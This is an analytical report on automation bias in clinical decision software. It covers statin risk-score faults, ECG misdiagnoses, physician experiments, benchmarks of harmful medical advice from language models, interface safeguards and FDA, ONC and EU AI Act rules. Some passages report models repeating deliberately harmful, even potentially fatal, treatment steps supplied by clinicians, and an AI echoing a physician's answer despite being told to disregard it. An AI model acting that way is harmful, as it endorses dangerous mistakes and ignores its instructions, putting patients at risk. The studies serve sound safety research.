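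Some patients probably went without a statin they should have been offered, and others took one they did not need. But TPP said most scores were only slightly wrong and just a "handful" of patients per practice had crossed a treatment threshold. Even five per practice would be 13,000 people. None of these accounts includes a count of the patients whose prescriptions were wrong.

Such a count would have been hard to produce. The corrected scores used each patient's latest data, so a patient's score could have risen from 8% to 12% because the fault was fixed or because the patient had aged. For patients already on statins, a corrected score below 10% could mean they had never needed the drug, or that it had lowered their cholesterol. NHS England advised doctors to explain this uncertainty and let patients choose whether to stay on the statin or try stopping it.

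The letter's order of priority fits the threshold model well, because the people furthest above the threshold had the most to lose from going untreated. Untreated patients whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more were first, along with untreated patients who had a condition that called for statins regardless of their score. Untreated patients whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20% were second, and patients on statins whose score had dropped below 10% were third.

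The MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to the affected patients to be low. This is plausible for an average patient, because most errors were small and a statin makes only a modest difference in any one year. But a low risk spread over many people can still cause a good deal of harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fault left 5,000 people with a 20% ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke without a statin for two years. About 4%, or 200, would have a heart attack or stroke in that time. If statins prevent a quarter of these, the fault would have caused 50. No GP could have identified those 50, because people with correct scores have heart attacks and strokes too.

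Correcting the records was also slow. According to Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*, about half of the affected practices had not opened their lists when NHS England checked. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) then offered practices £6.50 per affected patient, funded by TPP, to review the records. Practices had until 31 October 2017 to start any necessary treatment, about 18 months after TPP found the fault.

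A calculator without such a fault can still put people on the wrong side of the threshold. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* estimates that 3.8 million people in England could be misclassified as needing statins, depending on which reasonable model doctors used. Most of this possible misclassification came from whether the model allowed for changes in the rate of heart disease over time, though how it handled missing data also changed the predictions. The usual measures of a model's accuracy did not reveal the problem.

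### Patients treated for a heart rhythm they did not have

Most measurements of harm from diagnostic software come from written or simulated cases. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) instead followed wrong diagnoses through the records of real patients in southern Sweden. Atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter are abnormal heart rhythms that can cause strokes, so doctors often treat them with anticoagulants. Most modern ECG machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, also print a suggested diagnosis.

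Over six months, the machines at 31 health centres diagnosed one of the two rhythms in 988 patients. Experts reread the recordings and found that 89 of the diagnoses (9%) were wrong. The machines often made this mistake because an occasional extra heartbeat made a normal rhythm look irregular. In one case, the error occurred because the patient had moved a leg.

The researchers could find the doctor's interpretation for 77 of the 89 patients. Doctors had corrected the wrong automated diagnosis in 41 cases and accepted it in 36. As a result, 12 patients started anticoagulants they didn't need. Others had unnecessary heart scans or went to an emergency department, and one was referred for cardioversion, a procedure to reset the heart's rhythm. A cardiologist corrected the diagnosis in all nine cases where a doctor consulted one.

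The records showed no major bleeding among the 12 patients, but this is little reassurance in such a small group. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients per year on anticoagulants, so 12 patients treated for a year would be expected to have about half a bleed at most. The drugs still added a risk of bleeding, without any reduction in strokes to justify it. Five of the 12 later had their diagnosis corrected, but a wrong diagnosis can stay in the record and affect treatment for years.

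The study probably understates the total harm from these machines because it included only patients in whom the machine had reported an abnormal rhythm. It left out anyone whose atrial fibrillation the machine missed. The study also had no comparison group of doctors working without the printed diagnosis, so some of the 36 mistakes might have happened anyway.

Hospital doctors seem to correct wrong automated diagnoses more often. In two hospital studies that Lindow and colleagues cite, doctors corrected 76% and 85% of these errors, compared with 53% in the Swedish health centres. But the hospitals used different software and saw different patients, so experience with ECGs may not be the only reason for the difference.

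### Why doctors may not learn from the results

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors who follow wrong advice eventually notice that patients are not responding as predicted. They ran two online experiments, with 105 physicians in the first and 118 in the second.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing.

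Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers used the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second. The table also shows the overall recovery rates physicians would have seen on average, calculated from how often they gave the drug.

| | Drug works: "highly sensitive" | Drug works: "less sensitive" | Drug useless: "highly sensitive" | Drug useless: "less sensitive" |
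|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| All patients who recovered | 65% | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the labels look right. More of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, but only because more of them got the drug. A physician could discover the mistake only by comparing treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. Some fictitious patients also failed to recover because of the labels. About 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients went untreated, and six or seven of those 13 would have recovered with the drug.

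Finding out that the drug was useless required comparing treated and untreated patients. A physician who gave it to all 30 "highly sensitive" patients would have seen about 21 recover, but could not have known from that group that just as many would have recovered without it. Choosing whom to treat limits what a doctor can learn, because the doctor never sees what would have happened to the same patients under the other choice. The pneumonia model had a similar problem, because its records contained few patients with asthma who had received only usual care.

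But limited evidence can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, the average physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. That should have raised serious doubts about the drug, yet the physicians still rated it 47 for that group. They may have remembered the patients who took the drug and recovered, and paid little attention to the rest. Physicians who used the drug more also tended to rate it as more effective, though they may have used it more because they already believed in it.

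Some physicians may also have taken "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered. That share was 70%, and the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, so these physicians would have been nearly right about this group. This reading would not explain why the ratings for the other group were about 20 points lower.

The physicians saw only the label and the results, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Trusting the label at first was reasonable, and the treatment figures average over all 60 patients, including the early ones. Vinas and colleagues also relied on an online survey platform and on participants' own reports that they were doctors. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers found the same pattern among members of the public when the labels weren't specifically attributed to an AI, so the problem may have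 as much to do with labels as with AI.

Doctors in practice know more about their patients than the physicians in the experiment did, and they can rely on clinical trials. But they learn much less from the outcomes of their own treatment decisions. The physicians in the experiment found out at once whether each patient had recovered. If a GP wrongly withholds a statin, it may be ten years before the patient has a heart attack, which might have happened anyway.

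### Harmful advice from language models

A language model can recommend something dangerous or leave out something essential. Doctors can read a dangerous recommendation and object to it, but if the model leaves out an essential test, they have to think of the test themselves.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured errors of commission and omission on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to hide the patients' identities. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower counted as an error of commission, and leaving out one rated 7 or higher counted as an error of omission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

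The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four medical AI tools that look up published sources. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The tools that looked up sources made the fewest severe errors.

These are the rates of harm that might follow if a doctor did everything the model recommended and nothing else. A doctor might well order an obvious test that the model had not mentioned. The software that marked the answers was strict, and often counted actions as missing when the answer implied them without stating them. Many of the omissions were of advice to patients and follow-up appointments, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. The requirement that three physicians agree makes the evidence for the severe errors more convincing than the evidence for the milder ones.

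Wu and colleagues report that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model's advice. But a doctor who doesn't consult an AI still treats the patient, so doing nothing is a very low standard for judging the models.

In their trial, 101 US physicians wrote better treatment plans for these cases with access to GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources. Even with that access, they scored below the leading models working alone, partly because they left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had recommended. The trial scored written plans and did not involve treating patients.

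*IatroBench (2026)*, another test of medical advice, also found more harm from omissions. Each answer received one score for harmful recommendations and another for harmful omissions, with higher scores meaning more harm. The table shows four of the six models.

| Model | Average harm from omissions | Average harm from recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
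| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2 made the fewest harmful recommendations but left out more than Opus or Mistral, so a test that counted only harmful recommendations would have ranked it first. Opus's low score for omissions needs independent confirmation, because Opus was also the judge.

*No-Harm-Jury (2026)* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four language models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 questions from patients. This range can't be compared directly with Wu and colleagues' because the studies used different questions and definitions of harm, and patients have no medical training to help them catch errors.

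Doctors can also introduce the harmful idea themselves. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations (2026)* gave 21 models a clinician's reasoning that deliberately included harmful next steps. GPT-5, in its high-effort setting, repeated 59.3% of the mildly harmful steps and 25.9% of the potentially fatal ones. Most of the models also repeated the most dangerous steps less often, but GPT-5's rate of about a quarter is still high when the patient could die. Real clinicians would suggest fatal treatments far less often than in this test, but when one does, the model's answer may look like a second opinion supporting the mistake.

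## Which changes in design and workflow reduce misplaced reliance?

Hospitals and software developers can change how and when clinicians see automated advice. Some changes prompt clinicians to be careful at the right moment. Others hold back advice that is likely to mislead, so that clinicians don't have to spot the mistake. With either approach, clinicians who reject more wrong advice may also reject more right advice or take longer over each patient.

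### Signals of reliability

Doctors who are warned only that AI makes mistakes still don't know which advice to doubt. Qazi and colleagues tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026. Their earlier trial had found lower scores among physicians who got flawed ChatGPT advice. In the new study, they gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, after inserting serious errors into the advice for three of the cases.

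Some of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage and a coloured light for each piece of advice. According to the trial's registry entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself each rated their confidence in the advice. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if all three ratings were 100%.

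Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9), averaged over all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, it would be about 15 points on those cases. But part of it may have come from the cases with sound advice, if a reassuring light led doubtful physicians to accept it. The trial also can't separate the effects of the accuracy figure and the light, because the same physicians saw both.

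The light probably worked better in this trial than it would in a hospital. The researchers had introduced the errors by altering the advice, so a model that could solve the case had a good chance of recognising them. When GPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, it may well rate the wrong answer highly, and the other two models may make the same mistake.

A wrong signal could leave patients worse off than no signal. Suppose that doctors without a light catch 40% of a program's errors. With a red light they look harder and catch 70%, but without one they relax and catch only 20%. If *s* is the share of errors that get a red light:

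share of errors caught = s × 70% + (1 − s) × 20%

| Share of errors with a red light | Errors caught out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 30 |
| 40% | 20 |
| 20% | 15 |
| No light at all | 20 |

With these invented figures, the light does harm if it is red for fewer than 40% of errors. False alarms might also soon lead doctors to ignore the light. If the program is right about another 950 patients and the light is red for a fifth of them, doctors will see 190 red lights on correct advice and at most 50 on wrong advice.

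### Committing to a diagnosis first

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the program's answer has something to compare it with. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick judgements so that people think a case through.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 members of the public to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to replace, and its suggestion was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Three "forcing" designs withheld the suggestion at first: people answered before seeing it, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

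| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing also made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right. Based on the table, their accuracy in those cases was roughly 67%, compared with 72% when the suggestion appeared immediately.

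The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure worked no better than a plain explanation, which is a reason for caution about coloured lights. People also tended to handle wrong suggestions worst with the designs they liked most, so a hospital that chose software by user satisfaction could easily pick the wrong design.

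Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the timing of AI advice with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other diagnosed each case first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers. Both groups could also get a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed.

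Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. Physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case, which was not a statistically significant difference. It rose to a minute and a half, and became significant, after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

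These results don't favour having physicians answer before they consult the AI. However, the researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who followed it closely would usually score well. The trial therefore doesn't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. Physicians answered first in 146 cases. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of these cases and rose in 52.

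Both groups did better than the 75% that physicians scored with conventional resources. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues had found no clear benefit from GPT-4 on the same cases, and Everett and colleagues credit their system's collaborative design for the improvement. But their participants had more experience with AI than those in the earlier trial, and they pasted in the whole case instead of choosing what to type. The 75% also came from one group's first answers, which those physicians later revised, so some of that group's gain may be due to taking a second look.

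When the physician answers first, that answer can also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. The 3% is hard to interpret, because those physicians had seen the AI's list before they wrote their own. Even so, the AI sometimes followed the physician's answer despite an instruction to disregard it. A simple remedy is to withhold the physician's answer from the AI until both have finished.

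Other experiments suggest that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's gives limited protection. In Pesapane's study, breast radiologists often gave up correct first answers, and in the dermatology study, the order made little difference to doctors' final accuracy.

### Making the physician feel responsible

In the Radiological Society of North America article *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment with planted errors, suggests that automation bias may decrease if users feel accountable for their decisions. Liu and Wu tested this with 96 physicians in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*.

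Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning for each, and could then revise any answer that differed from the AI's. The researchers told one group that physicians bore full responsibility, and another that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third group had "dynamic" responsibility and saw reminders when they disagreed with the AI. A control group received no instructions about responsibility.

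| | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians they were fully responsible made no measurable difference, but with 24 people per group, the experiment could have missed an effect of several points. Reminders at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points (95% CI 4.3 to 20.7). The confidence gap is probably an average over each physician's ten cases, so a physician could do well on it without knowing which answers are wrong.

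The accuracy results are hard to explain. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their answers at similar rates, both higher than in the control group, but the dynamic group's final accuracy was 22 points higher than the equal group's. Most of the dynamic group's changes must have been improvements, compared with a much smaller share of the equal group's. Liu and Wu do not report how often the AI was wrong, so readers can't check whether the reminders helped physicians reject bad advice.

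The reminders may instead have increased reliance. The cases came from China's medical licensing exam, and GPT-5.2 probably got most of them right. If so, the control group's 59% means that physicians rejected a lot of good advice, and the reminders worked by making them reconsider it. That would still be useful, but as a remedy for algorithm aversion rather than overreliance.

The journal also warns readers that Liu and Wu registered the trial with a clinical trial registry only after running it, though they had filed their plan elsewhere beforehand. Participants faced no consequences for wrong answers, and reminders may lose their effect once physicians have seen hundreds of them.

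### Showing what is missing

A doctor can often resolve a doubtful diagnosis by learning one more fact. Besides listing its inputs and their sources, a program could mark the missing inputs and show how plausible values for them would affect the result.

For the patient with no record of whether they had surgery, the program would show a clot risk of 12% without an operation and 38% with one, instead of a single figure of 15%. With a treatment threshold of 20%, the doctor can see that the treatment decision depends on whether the patient had surgery. The program needn't flag every missing input. If another missing input had a coefficient of only 0.3, the risk would be 12% or 15%, both below the threshold, and the doctor could safely ignore the gap.

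The threshold model also shows how much a question is worth. With the same figures as before for surgery and treatment:

1. Without asking, the doctor faces an average risk of 17% and treats nobody, so the benefit is zero.
2. After asking, the doctor treats the 20% who had surgery. Each gains 0.89 units on average, where 1 unit is the harm of treating someone without a clot.
3. The question is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.89, or about 0.18 units per patient.

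Asking six patients does slightly more good than sparing one person an unnecessary treatment, and takes a few seconds each time.

The display becomes less useful as more inputs are missing. If the program also lacked data on whether the patient had had a previous clot, and that input had a coefficient of 1.0, the possible risks would run from 12% to 62%. In the Danish leukaemia system, where several important inputs were missing for most patients, many ranges would be too wide to guide a decision. The program could then show which one or two missing facts would be most likely to settle the decision.

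In the Wells score example, the program would not mark the false "Surgery: 0" as missing, so the doctor would need to see where that value came from, such as "No operation found in this hospital's records".

None of the trials above tested such a display with clinicians. The indirect evidence is mixed, because knowing which facts an algorithm used helped people predict product demand but did not stop radiologists from counting evidence twice.

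### Asking or refusing to answer

A doctor can overlook a note that a fact is missing. If the program asks for the fact before it answers, or refuses to answer without it, the doctor has no unsupported diagnosis to follow. Language models often do neither, as the tests with shortened conversations showed. The breast cancer calculator PREDICT does refuse, but counting its refusals doesn't show whether doctors then look for the missing fact or guess.

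The timing of suggestions also matters. In most of these experiments, somebody had already gathered the facts, so a question from the program could not uncover new information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised simulation in which physicians received suggestions while they were still gathering information. At that stage, a question about past operations could still change the diagnosis. But the paper reports a sign of overreliance, so early suggestions can have risks too.

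*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some evidence from a trial in real care, in which a chatbot called PreA assisted with some patients' consultations. Physicians' notes for these patients were nearly indistinguishable from notes for other patients, with no significant differences in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's text directly. That is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored everything the chatbot produced, including useful information. The notes also don't show how physicians responded when the chatbot was wrong.

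### Withholding advice that is likely to mislead

In a 2023 experiment on knee injuries, researchers tried to predict when advice would mislead clinicians, so that the software could withhold it. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament. They read every scan once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order. The table divides the 8,000 pairs of readings by who was right.

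| AI's diagnosis | Clinician alone | Share of readings | Clinician correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80.2% | 99.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 10.7% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 7.0% | 76% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.1% | 38% |

When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right alone, the clinician was wrong with the AI in 24% of readings (132). Some of these errors were probably ordinary variation between two readings, since clinicians also went from wrong to right while looking at a wrong AI diagnosis (last row), which the AI is unlikely to have caused.

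Clinicians working with the AI did unusually well. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, above the AI's own 91%. The screen showed how accurate the AI had been at each confidence level, with colour coding, and the clinicians had seen examples of its mistakes beforehand. These features may explain the result, but everyone with AI support had them, so the experiment can't show whether they mattered.

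None of the clinicians interviewed afterwards believed the AI had misled them. The main argument for letting software choose when clinicians should be careful is that people who don't notice they are following wrong advice can't be expected to choose the right moments themselves.

The AI's output ran from 0 (ligament intact) to 1 (torn). Its advice helped when the output was near either end, but clinicians were less accurate with the AI than without it when the output was between about 0.05 and 0.53. The researchers estimated how likely the advice was to correct or mislead a clinician at each output value, and proposed withholding it wherever it was more likely to mislead. They calculated that this would prevent 41.7% of the misleading events, or about 55 of 132.

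That figure comes from a simulation. For each scan on which the software would have withheld its advice, the researchers substituted the clinician's answer from the round without AI. They also developed and tested the rule on the same clinicians and scans, which tends to overstate a rule's benefit, so the benefit would probably be smaller with new scans.

Withholding the AI's advice also means that it can't correct clinicians' mistakes, and clinicians took about five seconds longer per scan without AI. The screen would need a clear notice that no AI advice is being given. Otherwise, clinicians may assume a blank screen means the scan is normal, as the mammogram readers may have done when the AI marked nothing.

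In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) propose a related approach, in which a second model selects which predictions to withhold. One of their concerns is that a system may be less accurate for some groups of patients. They conclude that withholding poor predictions can improve the joint performance of people and AI.

### Which measures depend on the clinician's attention?

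| Measure | Evidence that it reduces harm from wrong advice | Main cost or risk | Must the clinician notice something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured reliability signal | One randomised trial with physicians and planted errors | False reassurance when the signal is wrong | Yes |
| Diagnosis before advice | An experiment with the public; the physician trial had no planted errors | A minute or more per case | Yes, the disagreement |
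| Reminder of responsibility | One randomised experiment, with no separate results for wrong advice | Reminders may lose their effect | Yes |
| Display of missing inputs | Indirect | More to read | Yes |
| Question or refusal | Indirect | No answer when nobody can obtain the fact | No |
| Withholding misleading advice | A simulation based on real clinicians' readings | Some right advice lost | No |

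The coloured signal has the strongest direct evidence, though from a single preprint. Withholding advice has weaker evidence but may stay effective longer in daily use because it doesn't depend on the user's attention. Measures that depend on attention are likely to become less effective as a program improves and its errors become rarer. Developers would still have to recheck the rule for withholding advice when the program or the patients change.

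Withholding doubtful advice works only if the software can identify it. If an operation is missing from the patient's record, a program can assign high confidence to a wrong diagnosis, and a second model that reads the same record may produce the same diagnosis. Displaying sources could still help, although it relies on the clinician's attention.

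## What must developers disclose, and who is expected to catch the error?

In the United States, some decision support software is not regulated as a medical device if clinicians can see enough to judge its recommendations for themselves. The European Union treats most diagnostic software as a medical device and will require developers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. Both sets of rules leave clinicians to catch the errors that developers miss.

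### The American exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software is not a medical device under this law if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from sensors such as ECG leads.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
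3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how it interprets the criteria. The FDA issued this version on 29 January to replace one from 6 January, and the two differ only by a minor correction. The 6 January version made larger changes to the 2022 guidance without the FDA asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call unusual in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

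The guidance does not bind developers, who may meet the criteria in other ways. But the criteria are law, and the FDA regulates diagnostic software as a device if it fails any of them. The table shows how the agency classifies some examples.

| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure, with the guideline used and any missing inputs | Not a device | Meets all four criteria |
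| Predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Gives a single recommendation |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device | Urgent decision |
| Warns of possible sepsis | Device | Urgent decision and a specific diagnosis |
| Marks abnormalities on a scan | Device | Analyses an image |
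| Diagnoses a heart rhythm from an ECG | Device | Analyses a signal |

Most of the systems in the experiments on automation bias would be devices, however well they explained their results, because they read mammograms, X-rays or other images. A program that fills in the Wells score uses only ordinary medical information, but the FDA would probably regard it as a device too because a suspected clot in the lung is an emergency.

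### What the FDA recommends showing

For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the purpose of the software and the clinicians and patients it is intended for
- the inputs it requires, why they matter, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation, including groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable
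- relevant facts about the individual patient and anything the clinician should know about the inputs, such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values"

The kidney-failure software in the table shows how this would work. It shows the doctor how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each treatment, and whether the record lacks any expected information. Another program suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based partly on their daily step counts. It reports the number of days without step data, because these gaps could affect the recommendation.

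The FDA describes a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The program does not adequately disclose which inputs it uses or which of them most influenced a recommendation. It also lacks details, such as breast density and ethnicity, that would help doctors judge whether the results apply to their patients. The FDA would therefore regulate it as a device, despite the large dataset.

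The recommendation about missing values would help with the clot-risk program that filled in an average for surgery, but not with the false "Surgery: 0" in the Wells score, because the FDA does not generally ask developers to show the source of each value.

The FDA also wants recommendations to be based on inputs that "do not omit material information". Few scores could meet this standard if it were taken literally. For example, the Glasgow-Blatchford score for intestinal bleeding leaves out anticoagulants. A developer can more realistically list the inputs the software uses and leave the doctor to think of what is missing.

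More seriously, developers do not generally have to show that clinicians can use this information to catch errors. The FDA says only that some developers "may need to perform usability testing". Trials of explanations give little reason to assume that doctors will notice a wrong recommendation just because they can review its basis.

### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also says that automation bias causes errors of both commission and omission, and that it increases in urgent situations.

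The guidance supports that last claim with a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support, published by an aerospace institute. The medical evidence is weaker than the FDA's wording suggests, since a countdown made little clear difference to how often pathologists gave up correct answers. Excluding urgent software is still sensible because doctors need time to check a recommendation, whether or not haste also makes them more trusting. But doctors who have time can still miss errors, as the trial of flawed ChatGPT advice in Pakistan showed.

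The FDA still considers automation bias and urgency when deciding whether software is exempt, although law firms' summaries can give the impression that it does not. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency removed both factors from its discussion of the third criterion, which concerns whether software "supports" a clinician. Both remain under the fourth criterion, and software has to meet all four to be exempt. The 29 January correction deleted a remaining reference to urgency under the third criterion, so it did not open the exemption to emergency software.

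### When the software gives only one answer

The law refers to "recommendations" in the plural. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that in 2022 the FDA gave the plural significant weight when deciding which software to exempt. This caused problems for developers when good medical practice supported only one option, because adding weaker options to make a list would not help doctors.

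The FDA has kept its interpretation of the law but now uses enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets the criteria. The policy covers software that suggests one antibiotic, or one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". It does not cover a definitive diagnosis from an image, or a recommendation that needs immediate action.

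Covington points out that the FDA does not define how developers should decide whether a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. The judgement that the alternatives are improbable may be wrong, and showing only one diagnosis can make that error harder to catch. Suppose a program diagnoses pneumonia because its input omits the patient's recent operation. Listing a clot as the second possibility might remind the doctor to ask about surgery, but the doctor would not get that reminder if the program showed only pneumonia.

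A single answer is not always harder to check than a list, since a long list of unlikely diseases could make the important one easy to miss. A diagnostic program would probably be safer if it showed what would have to be true for the leading alternative diagnosis to become likely. The FDA's recommendation to display what is unknown about a patient could encourage developers to include this, but nothing requires them to.

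### Model cards in certified health records

A separate federal rule used to require disclosure whether or not the FDA considered the software a device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. The programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified records to avoid certain cuts in Medicare payments. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians had certified records in 2024.

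In late 2023, ONC finalised a requirement for developers to provide 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools, a list often called a model card. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the card had to cover the tool's intended use, target patients and users, known risks, training data, inputs and external validation. The requirement applied to tools that developers supplied as part of a certified record system, so it did not cover a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor opened separately.

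The requirement took effect at the start of 2025, and ONC proposed abolishing it before the end of that year. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement (TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* summarises its letter). The California Attorney General's letter to ONC about the proposal (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels.

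In its final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, ONC dropped many of its other proposed cuts but kept this one. From 28 December 2026, developers no longer have to provide the source attributes or follow the related risk-management requirements, so hospitals that want a model card will often have to negotiate for one. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* adds that developers may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and anti-discrimination laws.

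ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is plausible, since doctors often skim even the reasoning in front of them, but developers had an interest in ending the requirement. The cards may also have helped hospitals choose software even if few doctors used them. A buyer could have used one to discover, for example, that a tool had never been tested on pregnant women, the kind of information Mingels's Dutch clinicians asked for.

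A model card describes the tool rather than the patient, so it would not have revealed that an operation was missing from the patient's record. The repeal removes a check on whether software suits a hospital's patients, but does not affect the problem of missing information about individuals.

### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its main requirements for "high-risk" systems. Diagnostic AI usually qualifies because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Developers cannot avoid these requirements by making the software easy to review.

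Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also specify the input data and describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe any information the system can provide to help explain its output.

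Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

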